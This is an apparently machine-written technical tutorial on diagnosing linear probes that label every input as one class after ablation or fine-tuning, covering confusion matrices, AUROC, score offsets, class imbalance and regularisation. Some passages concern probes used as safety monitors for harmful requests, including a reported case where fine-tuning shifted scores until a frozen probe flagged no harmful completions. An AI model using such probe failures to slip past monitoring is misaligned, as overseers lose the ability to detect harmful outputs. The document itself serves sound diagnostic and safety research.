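# Diagnosing linear probes that predict one class for every input

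## What a linear probe measures and why a one-class output is ambiguous

A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activations to predict some property of the network's input, such as whether a sentence is true or whether a request is harmful. They often then change the network, for instance by deleting a direction from its activations or by training it further, and run the probe again. Sometimes the probe now gives every input the same label. This can happen because the change removed the property from the network, but it can also happen when the property is still there and just as easy to read, or when the probe's own training went wrong.

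### Activations and the residual stream

A neural network processes its input in steps called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and computes a new list, called activations. For one input at one layer, the activations form a vector h, which has a few thousand entries in a mid-sized language model. A language model splits its text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes such a vector for every token at every layer, so anyone who trains a probe has to pick a layer and a token position. The last token is a common choice because, in most language models, only its activations can depend on the whole text.

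Nearly all current language models are transformers, whose layers add to the vector instead of replacing it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write the effect of layer ℓ as

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output

where the attention part moves information between tokens and the MLP part (a multi-layer perceptron) transforms the vector of each token separately. The running sum is the residual stream, and it is where probes on language models usually take their activations from. Because layers add to the stream, information from an early layer can persist into later ones, and the same property can end up in the vector more than once, along different directions. That redundancy matters a good deal for what an ablation can achieve.

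### The probe

A linear probe turns the activation vector into a single number, the score:

s = w·h + b = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

The weights w, one for each entry of h, define a direction in the space of activations. The bias b is a single number added to every score. The probe predicts the positive class ("harmful", "true") when s exceeds a threshold, usually 0, and the negative class otherwise. The activations with a score of exactly 0 form a flat boundary perpendicular to w. Changing b slides this boundary along w without turning it, so raising b has the same effect as lowering the threshold by the same amount. Any component of h perpendicular to w has no effect on the score.

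Most researchers choose w and b by logistic regression. They collect activations for labelled inputs and convert each score to a probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), which is one half when s = 0. They then look for the w and b that minimise the average log loss, which is −log p for a positive example and −log(1 − p) for a negative one. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, point out that this problem is convex, so any local minimum is also a global minimum. Researchers also add a penalty on large weights, because a probe with thousands of weights can easily memorise a small training set.

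*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) trains a probe in a fairly typical way. It takes 1,600 statements from four datasets, records the activations at the last token of each, rescales every entry to mean 0 and variance 1, and fits a logistic regression with a penalty on the squared weights. It then applies the same probe to fine-tuned versions of the model. The rescaling is part of the probe, because the weights only make sense on activations rescaled in the same way as the training data.

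Alain and Bengio compared their probes to thermometers. They placed the probes at many points in a network and trained them separately so that the measurement would not disturb the model. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical survey of the method, traces the idea to two slightly earlier studies, from 2015, that trained classifiers on word embeddings. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) summarises how probes have since become safety monitors as well as diagnostic tools.

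### Interventions, frozen probes and refitted probes

An intervention is any deliberate change to a network or its activations. Ablation removes part of either one, such as the component of each activation that lies along one direction. Steering adds a vector to the activations while the network runs. Concept erasure edits the activations so that a chosen class of predictors can no longer recover a concept from them. Fine-tuning trains the network further, and the updated weights change the activations in ways nobody specified in advance.

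After an intervention, a researcher can probe the network again with either a frozen probe or a refitted one. A frozen probe keeps the w, b and threshold it had before the intervention, so it tests whether the old rule still works. For a refitted probe, the researcher repeats the training procedure from scratch on activations recorded after the intervention, which tests whether some linear rule works now. The two results can differ. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) draws the same distinction for successive checkpoints of a model.

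Neither a frozen probe nor a refitted one is always better. A frozen probe's weights are fixed, so any change in its scores must come from the activations or their preprocessing, but it can't detect a signal whose direction has changed. A refitted probe can follow the signal, but both the activations and the fit may have changed. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports a frozen and a refitted truth probe that both scored 1.000 on validation data. When both were tested on the same set of trials of a different kind, the frozen probe scored 0.986 and the refitted probe scored 0.080. The refitted probe had learned something that coincided with truth in its training data but not in those trials. The paper also warns against assuming that the frozen direction is right.

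### A probe that labels everything positive

Suppose a probe detects harmful requests, and the test set holds 100 harmful and 100 harmless ones. Before an ablation, the probe labels 98 of each correctly, so its accuracy is 98%. After the ablation, it labels all 200 requests harmful. It is right about the 100 harmful ones and wrong about the 100 harmless ones, so its accuracy is 50%.

This probe labels every request harmful, so its 50% accuracy is just the share of harmful requests in the test set. A probe that guessed at random could also score about 50%, but it would label about half of each class harmful. If the test set had contained 180 harmful requests and 20 harmless ones, the same useless output would have been 90% accurate.

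A label records only which side of the threshold the score fell on, so 200 "harmful" labels don't show that the ablated model now treats every request as harmful. If the ablation deleted everything in h that the probe's weights respond to, every score would equal b, and the sign of b would decide all 200 labels. The researcher's training run had already set b before the ablation.

A one-class output is ambiguous because the threshold reduces each score to one of two labels, so very different sets of scores can produce the same 200 labels. This leaves three explanations to distinguish.

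One explanation is that the probe's training failed. This is most plausible when the probe with 50% accuracy was refitted. The researcher may have had too few examples, or used a penalty so strong that the weights shrank to almost zero and the bias determined every label. Failed training is less likely for a frozen probe that reached 98% on held-out inputs, though 98% on its own training inputs would prove little. Even a well-trained frozen probe can fail if the activations are rescaled differently than they were in training. A reader who sees only "98% before, 50% after" in a write-up cannot tell whether the second number came from a frozen probe or a refitted one.

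Alternatively, the scores may have moved past the threshold while the two classes stayed apart. Suppose that before the ablation, harmful requests averaged about +4 and harmless ones about −4, with a standard deviation of 2 in each class. If the ablation raises every score by 10, the averages become about +14 and +6. Almost every score is then above 0, but the averages are still 8 points apart. Subtracting 10 from the bias would restore the 98% accuracy.

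Such shifts do occur in real models. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set the thresholds of probes for harmful prompts so that they flagged 1% of benign prompts, and then replaced the underlying model with an updated one. In the worst of 18 comparisons, a move from the base version of the open model Mistral-7B to its instruction-tuned version, the share of benign prompts above the threshold rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The ordering of the scores barely changed. AUROC, the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18 comparisons. Flagging 15% of benign prompts is still far from a one-class output, but *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports a much larger shift in the opposite direction. During fine-tuning,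 the scores of both harmful and benign completions fell across a frozen probe's boundary until the probe flagged no harmful completions, although the two classes remained separable.

The remaining explanation, and the one people usually have in mind, is that the linearly readable signal was lost. Harmful and harmless requests might now both score around +6 with the same spread, and then no choice of threshold would help. But the signal is lost only if no linear probe can recover it, and a frozen probe can only show that the signal has gone from its own direction w. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, gives a two-number example. Let the activations hold a binary property y twice, as h = (y, y), and let the probe use only the first entry. An ablation that sets this entry to zero leaves h = (0, y). The old probe is now useless, but a refitted probe recovers y perfectly from the second entry.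 Jiang found the same pattern in trained networks. In one small model that tracked whether a string of bits held an odd or even number of ones, a probe's accuracy was 0.987 before its direction was ablated, and a refitted probe reached 0.988 afterwards.

More than one of these explanations can apply at once. If a new threshold lifts the probe in the example from 50% to 80%, the shift explains 30 of the missing 48 points, and something else must explain the other 18. Ravulapalli and Chadha report a similar mixture on a task where a model must remember which item belongs to which name. Over the training stages after pretraining, the accuracy of a frozen probe fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while that of a probe refitted at each checkpoint fell only to 0.792. Refitting therefore recovered about half of the loss (0.078 of 0.150). The other half may come from a weaker linear signal or a worse fit,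 and the two accuracies alone are not enough to tell which.

*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) reports a case closer to the one-class example. On a balanced test set, a frozen probe's accuracy after fine-tuning was as low as 0.500 in some conditions. Recalibrating the threshold on benign prompts raised the lowest accuracy only to 0.595. The recalibration targeted a 5% false-positive rate rather than the best accuracy, so lost signal may not explain all of the remaining shortfall.

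### Decodable, represented, used

Even a linear probe that works correctly measures only whether a linear classifier can decode a property. A property is decodable if a classifier of a stated kind can predict it from the activations better than a constant predictor could. People often also want to know whether the property is represented or used, which a linear probe does not measure. A property is represented if the activations carry the property itself, in any form, and not just something correlated with it. The model uses the property if its later computation depends on it, so that changing that part of the activations would change what the model does.

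A property can be present without being linearly decodable. Alain and Bengio trained probes throughout ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. A probe on the raw image misclassified 99% of validation images, while a probe on the last block of layers misclassified 31%. The layers cannot add information about the category, because the network's only source of information about the photograph is the image itself. They rearrange the information already there until a linear classifier can use it. An intervention could presumably do the reverse by scrambling a property into a form that no linear probe can recover, while leaving all the information about it in the activations.

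Early probing studies often overlooked this. Belinkov quotes several that took low accuracy to mean the network did not represent the property, or at least not in a usable way. Barez and colleagues list that inference as an inappropriate use of probing.

A probe can also appear to find a concept that the activations don't encode. Barez and colleagues give the example of word frequency, which correlates with part of speech, so a probe may appear to find parts of speech in activations that reflect only how common each word is. Belinkov notes that probes extract a surprising amount even from networks with random weights, which is one reason probing studies need control probes. There is also no agreed definition of "represented". Barez and colleagues require what they call a feature both to predict a concept and to have a causal role in the model's behaviour. By that standard, no probe result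 could establish a feature without an intervention.

Whether the model uses a property is a separate question from whether a probe can decode it. Belinkov describes experiments by Elazar and colleagues, who removed decodable linguistic properties from a language model's activations and found that removing a highly decodable property did not necessarily reduce performance much. In Jiang's two-number example, ablating the first copy of y ruins the model's output if the later layers depend on that copy, but does no harm if they depend on the second. A refitted probe succeeds in both cases.

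Ravulapalli and Chadha found that a probe could recover the correct item in 73% of the trials that gpt-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI, got wrong. They use a small construction to show that this result does not imply that the model had the answer and discarded it on the way to the output. Let a hidden state hold a bit z, and let the model compute two output scores, 0 for class zero and z − 2 for class one. The second score is either −2 or −1, so class zero always wins and the model gives the same answer to every input, even though the second score determines z exactly.

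## Reading the scores before trusting the accuracy

When a probe labels every input positive, the researcher usually still has the probe's score and the true class for each test input. These are enough for a first diagnosis without training anything new.

### The confusion matrix

The confusion matrix counts the test inputs in four groups. True positives (TP) are positive examples that the probe labels positive, and false negatives (FN) are positive examples that it labels negative. True negatives (TN) are negative examples that it labels negative, and false positives (FP) are negative examples that it labels positive. For the ablated probe that called all 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests harmful, TP = 100, FN = 0, FP = 100 and TN = 0. FN and TN include every negative prediction, so if both are zero, the probe labeled every input positive.

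The share of the N test inputs predicted positive, (TP + FP)/N, is 100% for a probe that predicts positive for every input and about 50% for one that guesses at random. It can be calculated without true labels, so it also works on unlabelled data. A share close to the base rate doesn't prove that the probe works, since random guesses can match it.

Accuracy, (TP + TN)/N, flatters a one-class output when that class is common, as Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, point out. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the accuracy on each class:

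balanced accuracy = ½ [TP/(TP + FN) + TN/(TN + FP)]

A probe that predicts one class for every input gets every example of that class right and every example of the other wrong, so its balanced accuracy is 50% at any base rate, even on the test set of 180 harmful and 20 harmless requests where plain accuracy was 90%. Random guessing also gives 50%, so the share predicted positive is still needed to distinguish the two cases. Balanced accuracy also requires both classes in the test set, because with only harmful requests TN + FP = 0 and the calculation divides by zero.

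The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the correlation between the true and the predicted labels, and runs from −1 to +1:

MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

If the probe never predicts negative, TN + FN = 0 and the MCC formula gives 0/0. Chicco and Jurman define the coefficient as 0 in this case, because if the two zeros in the matrix are replaced with a small number ε, the coefficient approaches 0 as ε does. This convention is reasonable, but 0 is also the expected value for random guessing, and some software prints it without a warning. A reader who sees only "MCC = 0" cannot tell whether the probe guessed or predicted one class for every input.

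A later paper relates the coefficient to the share predicted positive. Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*, write φ for the base rate and β for the share predicted positive, and derive

MCC = √[φ(1 − φ) / (β(1 − β))] × (TPR + TNR − 1)

where TPR and TNR are the accuracies on the positive and the negative class. As β approaches 1, the square root grows without limit while the bracket approaches 0, so a handful of inputs decides the result. With 1,000 examples of each class and everything labelled positive, MCC is undefined. If one negative example drops below the threshold, MCC becomes 0.02, and with ten it is 0.07. Chicco and colleagues recommend MCC over balanced accuracy in many settings, but they also concede that no single figure can be as informative as the full matrix.

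### AUROC and ties

AUROC compares the scores of positive and negative examples, so it doesn't depend on the threshold. Each pair of one positive and one negative example gets 1 point if the positive example has the higher score and half a point if the scores are equal, and AUROC is the total divided by the number of pairs. If the positive examples score 3 and 1 and the negative ones 1 and 0, the four pairs get 1, 1, ½ and 1, so AUROC is 3.5/4 = 0.875.

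Published definitions often leave out the half point for ties. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), a study that trains linear probes to detect errors, defines AUROC as the probability that the positive example's score is strictly greater than the negative example's. Ties are so rare in ordinary scores that the omission makes no difference. But if a probe gives every input the same score, the strict definition yields 0, the same value as for a perfectly reversed probe, while the half-point rule yields 0.5.

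AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so adding a constant to every score, or applying any other strictly increasing function, leaves it unchanged. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) criticises AUROC for this, because a doctor who acts on a threshold needs scores whose absolute values are meaningful. When a probe predicts one class for every input, this insensitivity is useful because AUROC shows whether the probe still ranks the classes correctly despite a misplaced threshold.

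Computing AUROC from the raw scores s is safer than computing it from the probabilities p, because in 32-bit arithmetic p rounds to exactly 1 once s exceeds about 17. If the harmful requests score around 30 and the harmless ones around 20, every probability rounds to 1 and AUROC falls from nearly 1 to 0.5.

If the scores in each class follow a normal distribution with the same standard deviation σ, AUROC has a simple formula. Let μ₊ and μ₋ be the mean scores of the positive and negative class, and let d = (μ₊ − μ₋)/σ be the separation between them. The difference between a random positive and a random negative score is then also normal, with mean μ₊ − μ₋ and standard deviation σ√2. The probability that it is above 0 is

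AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026), a theoretical paper on probes for social bias, uses this formula in its proofs.

### The offset, and three probes with the same accuracy

A shift in the scores needs a measure of its own. The offset is the distance of the mean score from the threshold t in standard deviations:

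offset = [(μ₊ + μ₋)/2 − t] / σ

The mean is the average of the two class means, so it does not depend on how many examples of each class the test set contains. The standard deviation is measured within a class because the standard deviation of all scores together grows with the distance between the class means, which would make the same shift look smaller for a good probe than for a bad one.

For normal scores, the offset o and the separation d together determine the balanced accuracy:

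balanced accuracy = ½ [Φ(d/2 + o) + Φ(d/2 − o)]

Suppose that before an intervention the class means are +2 and −2, the standard deviation is 1 and the threshold is 0. Then d = 4 and o = 0. Balanced accuracy is Φ(2) = 97.7%, which equals plain accuracy if the test set is balanced, and AUROC is Φ(4/√2) = 0.998.

In case A, every score rises by 5, so the class means become +7 and +3. Nearly all positive examples still score above the threshold, but so do 99.87% of the negative ones, and accuracy falls to 50.1%. In case B, the scores of both classes have a mean of +5 and a standard deviation of 1, so the probe labels almost every input positive and the scores carry no information about the class. In case C, every score equals the bias b, which happens to be positive.

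| | Before | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class means | +2, −2 | +7, +3 | +5, +5 | b, b |
| Standard deviation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Offset | 0 | 5 | 5 | undefined |
| Share predicted positive | 50% | 99.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy | 97.7% | 50.1% | 50% | 50% |
| AUROC | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The 0.1-point difference in accuracy is too small to distinguish case A from cases B and C. With 100 examples of each class, there is an 87% chance that the probe in case A labels every example positive, which would make its confusion matrix identical to theirs.

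The offset is 5 in both case A and case B. It shows that the threshold is wrong for these scores, but not whether a better one exists. A threshold of 5 would restore the original accuracy in case A, which AUROC shows before anyone fits a new threshold, but no threshold would help in case B.

AUROC cannot distinguish case B from case C, but the standard deviation of the scores can. In practice, the scores in case C are rarely identical because the network's arithmetic introduces rounding errors, and AUROC then depends on how those errors are ordered. If the standard deviation has fallen by a factor of a million from its value before the intervention, the run is case C regardless of its AUROC.

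Constant scores mean that w·h no longer varies between inputs. The ablation may have removed the direction the probe uses, or a refitted probe may have weights of zero. The code may also have recorded activations at the wrong token. If every prompt opens with the same words, the activations at those words are identical for all inputs in most language models, because later text cannot affect them.

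### A real case in between

Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, trained probes in four open language models to tell correct medical answers from incorrect ones, using texts in textbook style. They then applied the frozen probes to other facts, written in the same style and also rewritten as patient questions, clinical notes and colloquial posts. A frozen probe's scores can shift when either the inputs or the model changes, and they changed only the inputs.

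For the model Gemma-3-4B, the probe's accuracy was 69.5% on textbook prose and 53.5% on clinical notes. Mishra and colleagues also report an F1 score, 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), of 0.191 for the notes. With 100 correct and 100 incorrect statements, only one confusion matrix fits both this F1 score and the 53.5% accuracy: TP = 11, FN = 89, FP = 4 and TN = 96. The probe classified 15 of the 200 statements as correct, so it was close to predicting one class for every input, this time the negative class.

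The threshold caused part of the drop in accuracy. Using the best threshold for the clinical notes raised accuracy to 61.5%, recovering 8 of the 16 lost points. That figure is optimistic because the threshold was chosen and tested on the same 200 statements. AUROC was also lower, at 0.613 compared with 0.768 for textbook prose, so the scores were not only offset but also less well separated along the probe's direction.

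Mishra and colleagues also found that for another model, Llama-3-8B, the best cutoff on the probe's probability was 0.64 for textbook prose, 0.97 for patient questions, 1.00 for clinical notes and 0.04 for colloquial posts. They conclude that a change of style preserves the probe's ranking but not its score scale. This somewhat overstates how well the ranking holds up, as AUROC fell from 0.808 to between 0.681 and 0.730. They also chose the best layer separately for each style, so some of the variation in cutoffs may come from comparing different probes.

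### Histograms of the scores

A histogram of the scores for each class, on a common axis with the threshold marked, shows most of this. Case A gives two humps that both lie to the right of the threshold, case B gives one hump on top of the other, and case C gives a single spike. Drawing the same plot for the scores before the intervention, with the same axis, also helps.

Histograms can also reveal patterns that AUROC hides. Suppose an ablation works on 70% of the inputs and leaves the other 30% untouched. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* derives the AUROC for a mixture of this kind, in which a share α of each class carries the signal and the remaining examples score around the midpoint regardless of class:

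AUROC = α²Φ(d/√2) + 2α(1 − α)Φ(d/(2√2)) + (1 − α)²/2

The three terms cover pairs in which both examples carry the signal, one does, or neither does. With α = 0.3 and d = 4, AUROC is 0.72. An ablation that weakened the signal equally in all inputs, to a separation of about 0.83, would also give 0.72. The histograms would differ, because the untouched inputs in the first case give each class a shoulder on its own side, while the second case has only two humps slightly apart.

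The two classes can have different score distributions even when AUROC is 0.5. Suppose the negative examples score around 0, half of the positive ones around −4 and the other half around +4, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. A positive example is then as likely to score below a negative one as above it, so AUROC is 0.5. But the distance of a score from 0 identifies the class almost perfectly, and the histogram makes this obvious.

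Test sets that mix several kinds of input need a histogram for each kind. If the scores for half of the inputs shift by +5, as in case A, and the rest do not, the AUROC over the whole test set is 0.81, although it is still 0.998 within each half. A researcher who saw only the 0.81 might wrongly report a partial loss of signal.

### AUROC of 0.5 or less

A frozen probe's scores depend only on its own direction w, so its AUROC is only a lower bound on what the best linear probe could achieve. This holds even when the AUROC is 0.5 and the scores have a normal spread. Suppose that before fine-tuning the classes have a separation of 4 along w, that the spread within each class is the same in every direction, and that fine-tuning rotates the difference between the class means by an angle θ without shrinking it. The separation along w is then 4·cos θ. The frozen probe's AUROC is 0.92 at 60°, 0.69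 at 80° and 0.5 at 90°, while a probe along the new direction would still reach 0.998 at every angle.

If the difference turns further, AUROC falls below 0.5, and at 120° it is 0.08. Such a value does not mean that the signal is weak. A score with an AUROC of 0.08 orders the classes very well, only the wrong way round, and flipping its sign gives 0.92. (Values slightly below 0.5 mean little, because with 100 examples in each class chance alone easily produces anything from 0.42 to 0.58.)

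A reversal probably comes most often from a labeling mistake, such as a new data file that codes harmful as 0 where the old one used 1. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* guards against such mistakes by fixing in advance which end of each score should indicate an error. But a reversal can also be real. Mishra and colleagues used the entropy of a model's output, a measure of its uncertainty, to detect wrong answers. For Llama-3-8B on colloquial text, this score had an AUROC of 0.365. They found that this model's more uncertain outputs were more often correct, and suggest that its short yes-or-no answers dominated the entropy.

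For a refitted probe, a faulty split between training and test data can also push AUROC below 0.5. This can happen when each fact appears once with a correct answer and once with an incorrect one, and the split puts one version in the training set and the other in the test set. A probe that has memorised which facts had the correct answer in training will then give their incorrect versions high scores in testing. Mishra and colleagues kept both versions of a fact on the same side of the split.

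Leave-one-out cross-validation can produce an AUROC of exactly 0 on data with no signal. Suppose there are 100 positive and 100 negative examples, and the probe is refit on the other 199 each time one is held out. A probe that finds no signal outputs the fraction of positives in its training data, which is 99/199 = 0.497 when the held-out example is positive and 100/199 = 0.503 when it is negative. Every negative example then scores higher than every positive one, so the AUROC over the 200 held-out scores is 0. If a frozen probe had a high AUROC on the same test inputs before the intervention, faults in the split can't explain the drop, and a reversed direction or changed label coding is more likely.

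| Pattern in the scores | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| One class predicted, AUROC close to its old value, large offset (case A) | The scores have moved past the threshold | Fit a new threshold on labelled data |
| One class predicted, AUROC near 0.5, usual spread (case B) | The probe's direction no longer separates the classes | Refit the probe to look for other directions |
| All scores equal, up to rounding (case C) | The ablation removed the probe's direction, the weights are zero, or the code recorded identical activations | Inspect the size of w and the variance of the activations |
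| AUROC clearly lower than before but above 0.5 | Weaker separation, loss in some inputs only, or different shifts in different groups | Plot histograms for each group, then refit |
| AUROC well below 0.5 | Reversed direction, swapped labels or a faulty split | Check the label coding and the split before refitting |

### Probes with more than two classes

A probe for several classes has a separate w and b for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. If the same class scores highest on every input, the probe always predicts that class. Its overall accuracy can still be high if that class is common. For example, if the data has seven classes and one accounts for 80% of the examples, a probe that always predicts that class has an overall accuracy of 80%. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the seven classes, is only 1/7, or about 14%.

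The labels in Jiang's work on real program code are skewed in this way. The label of each token in a Python function is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones. Most code is shallowly nested, so only 7 of the 16 possible labels occurred in 2,000 chunks, and a larger sample did not contain the rest. Overall and balanced accuracy differed by up to 0.55. Probes at the input layer, before most of the network's computation, already had an overall accuracy of 85.9% in one model and 81.6% in another. Jiang attributes these high figures to the skewed labels and warns against drawing conclusions from the absolute accuracies.

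Skew also makes 1/K the wrong baseline for K classes. In a related task with artificial bracket strings and 11 possible depths, Jiang takes chance to be 1/11, or 9.1%. In a separate control, Jiang reports that a baseline using only a token's position reaches 24.2%. A probe at 24% on this task would look well above chance even if it used nothing in the activations except position.

The confusion matrix for K classes has K rows and K columns, and a one-class output fills a single column. The other checks apply to each class in turn, with that class as positive and all others as negative. Adding a constant to one class's scores can make the probe predict that class for every input, but it leaves the AUROC of those scores unchanged, as in case A. Classes absent from the test set have no accuracy or AUROC, so the average must leave them out. In the seven-label example, dividing by all 16 possible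 labels would lower the constant probe's average accuracy from 14% to 6%.

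## Faults in the probe's own training

Faulty training can make a probe predict one class for every input, whatever the intervention did to the network. Refitted probes are the most vulnerable, but a frozen probe can also fail this way if the activations are rescaled incorrectly or read incorrectly from the network.

### Comparing the loss with a constant predictor's

A probe whose weights are all zero gives every input the same probability. The best constant predictor outputs the base rate π, and its average log loss is

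L₀ = −π ln π − (1 − π) ln(1 − π)

This is 0.693 when the classes are equal and 0.199 when 5% of the examples are positive. The most useful single test of a probe's training is to compare its log loss with L₀, on both the training data and held-out data. (For the held-out comparison, the constant is still the training base rate, but its loss comes from the held-out labels.)

A properly fitted probe's training loss can't exceed L₀. Setting w = 0 and choosing the bias that yields the base rate gives a loss of L₀ with no penalty. The fitted probe's loss and penalty combined can't be higher than that, so its loss alone can't be either. A higher training loss means that the optimiser missed the minimum or that the code has a bug. This argument assumes that the bias isn't penalised. It also applies only to the loss that the optimiser minimised, so if training used class weights, L₀ must be computed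 with the same weights.

A training loss equal to L₀ is harder to interpret, and usually comes with a w close to zero. If the penalty is weak, a probe with more weights than training examples can fit almost any labels, even random ones, so it can usually get below L₀ even when the activations hold no signal. If such a probe is stuck at L₀, the likelier causes are a strong penalty, an optimiser that stopped early or activations that are the same for every input.

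The norm of w (its length as a vector) is comparable only between probes trained on activations of the same scale. The standard deviation of w·h across inputs avoids this problem and directly measures how much the activations affect the score.

| Training loss | Held-out loss | Size of w | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above L₀ | Any | Any | The optimiser has not converged, or the code has a bug |
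| About L₀ | About L₀ | Near zero | Penalty too strong, training too short, identical activations or no linear signal |
| Far below L₀ | L₀ or above | Large | The probe has memorised its training data |
| Below L₀ | Below L₀ | Moderate | The probe has found a signal, and the base rate or threshold explains the labels |

### Unequal classes

A probe can predict one class for nearly every input even when its training worked and the signal is real. Suppose that 95% of the inputs are negative and that the probe sees a single activation x. In the negative class x follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and in the positive class the mean is 1. The density of x in the positive class is e^(x − 0.5) times its density in the negative class. By Bayes' rule, the log odds that an input is positive are then

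ln[p/(1 − p)] = (x − 0.5) − ln 19 = x − 3.44

With enough data, logistic regression converges to this rule, with w = 1 and b = −3.44. It predicts positive only when x exceeds 3.44, which is true of 0.7% of the positive examples and 0.03% of the negative ones. On a test set of 50 positive and 950 negative examples, it has a 53% chance of predicting negative for every example.

The probe's accuracy is 95.01%, barely above the 95% of a constant predictor. No other threshold would give a higher accuracy, because a lower one would add more false positives than true positives. But the probe's AUROC is 0.76, and its log loss is 0.175, compared with 0.199 for the constant predictor.

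Unequal classes can also make a partial loss of signal look total. If an ablation reduces the separation between the class means from 4 standard deviations to 1, then at the same base rate, a probe fitted before the ablation flags 90% of the positive examples and one refitted afterward flags 0.7%. AUROC falls only from 0.998 to 0.76.

One common remedy is class weighting, which multiplies the loss on each positive example by 19 so that both classes count equally. This removes the ln 19 from the formula and leaves a probe with the score x − 0.5. Another is random oversampling, which repeats each positive example about 19 times and has the same effect. Random undersampling discards 18 of every 19 negative examples. This leaves only a tenth of the data for estimating the same rule, which is a serious drawback for a probe with thousands of weights. The researcher can also keep the trained probe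 and predict positive whenever p exceeds 5% instead of 50%.

| Method | Positives flagged | Negatives flagged | Probe's p at x = 1 (true value 8%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.7% | 0.03% | 8% |
| Class weighting | 69% | 31% | 62% |
| Resampling to equal classes | 69% | 31% | 62% |
| Threshold on p moved to 5% | 69% | 31% | 8% |

All three remedies give the same labels in this example, but weighting and resampling distort the probabilities. Both methods produce the probabilities that would be right if half of all inputs were positive.

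In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) used logistic regression to predict which ovarian tumours were malignant in 3,369 women, 20% of whom had a malignant one. Without correction, the model detected only 31% of the malignant tumours at a threshold of 0.5. Correcting the imbalance, or moving the threshold to the training base rate of 19.2%, raised this to between 69% and 75%. AUROC was about 0.79 to 0.80 with every method. The corrected models overestimated the log odds by 1.32 to 1.50, close to the 1.44 expected from the training base rate.

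*Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results across ten clinical datasets and several kinds of model. Resampling lowered AUROC by 0.002 to 0.01 and raised the mean squared error of the probabilities by 0.029 to 0.080. For logistic regression, subtracting the 2.94 back out of the bias should correct most of the error that resampling adds to the probabilities. But the paper cites simulations by Carriero and colleagues, with several machine-learning methods, in which recalibration did not fully correct the probabilities. The clinical models mostly had far fewer inputs than a probe, so the exact figures may not apply to probes.

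Moving the threshold is therefore the better default for a probe. Using the 5% threshold means treating a missed positive as 19 times as bad as a false alarm, so someone who weighs these errors differently should choose another value. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes choosing the threshold on validation data by minimising a weighted combination of the two error rates.

### A penalty that shrinks the weights

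The usual regularization penalty applies to the probe's weights w but not to its bias b. As the penalty gets stronger, w shrinks towards zero and b moves towards the log odds of the base rate. Once w is small enough, the probe predicts the more common class for every input.

A strong penalty can make the probe predict one class for every input long before w reaches zero. Suppose 60% of the training examples are harmful, so the base-rate log odds are ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41, and the penalty has left harmful requests with an average score of 0.49 and harmless ones with 0.29, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in each class. All the scores are above 0, so the probe calls everything harmful. The classes are still 4 standard deviations apart, and AUROC is 0.998. The log loss is 0.63, only a little below the constant predictor's 0.67.

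With equal classes, the same penalty would have had little effect on the predicted labels, because the boundary would still lie midway between the two class averages. A strongly penalised probe can therefore appear to work on balanced data but predict one class for every input when the data is slightly unbalanced.

The remedy is to try penalties across several orders of magnitude and choose between them by held-out log loss. Software conventions can lead to the wrong penalty. In scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, the setting C multiplies the sum of the losses over all examples, so a smaller C means a stronger penalty. Jiang compared settings on 64,000 training examples with 11 classes. With C = 1/n, where n is the number of training examples, the penalty was 64,000 times stronger than with C = 1, and accuracy at one layer fell from 0.978 to 0.418.

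### Activations on very different scales

In many language models, a few entries of the activation vector are hundreds of times larger than the rest. This interferes with both the penalty on the probe's weights and the optimiser. An entry with a standard deviation of 0.01 needs a weight 100 times larger than an entry with a standard deviation of 1 to have the same effect on the score, and a penalty on squared weights penalises that larger weight 10,000 times as much. The probe will therefore tend to ignore small entries, even if they carry the signal.

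With plain gradient descent, by contrast, one very large entry slows training along the others, because the steps must be small enough to stay stable along that entry. If it has a standard deviation of 100 and the rest have 1, training along the rest is about 10,000 times slower.

Rescaling every entry to mean 0 and variance 1 fixes both problems. Jiang computes the means and standard deviations on the training split only, so that the test data cannot influence the probe. Applying the probe without this rescaling can shift every score. Suppose an entry had a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10 in training, and the probe gives it a weight of 1 after rescaling. When the entry is at its mean, it should contribute 0 to the score. Without rescaling, it contributes 50, which may be enough to make the probe label every input positive.

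To use the probe on raw activations, a researcher must divide each weight by that entry's standard deviation and adjust the bias. Jiang does this before ablating a probe's direction, because the ablation would otherwise remove a different direction from the one the probe uses.

Rescaling can go wrong after an ablation. If the ablation sets an entry to the same value for every input, that entry's standard deviation is zero, and simple code will divide zero by zero. If the entry still varies slightly because of rounding errors, rescaling inflates those errors to the size of a real feature. Listing the entries whose standard deviation fell sharply after the ablation and leaving them out can prevent both problems.

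### Stopping the optimiser too early

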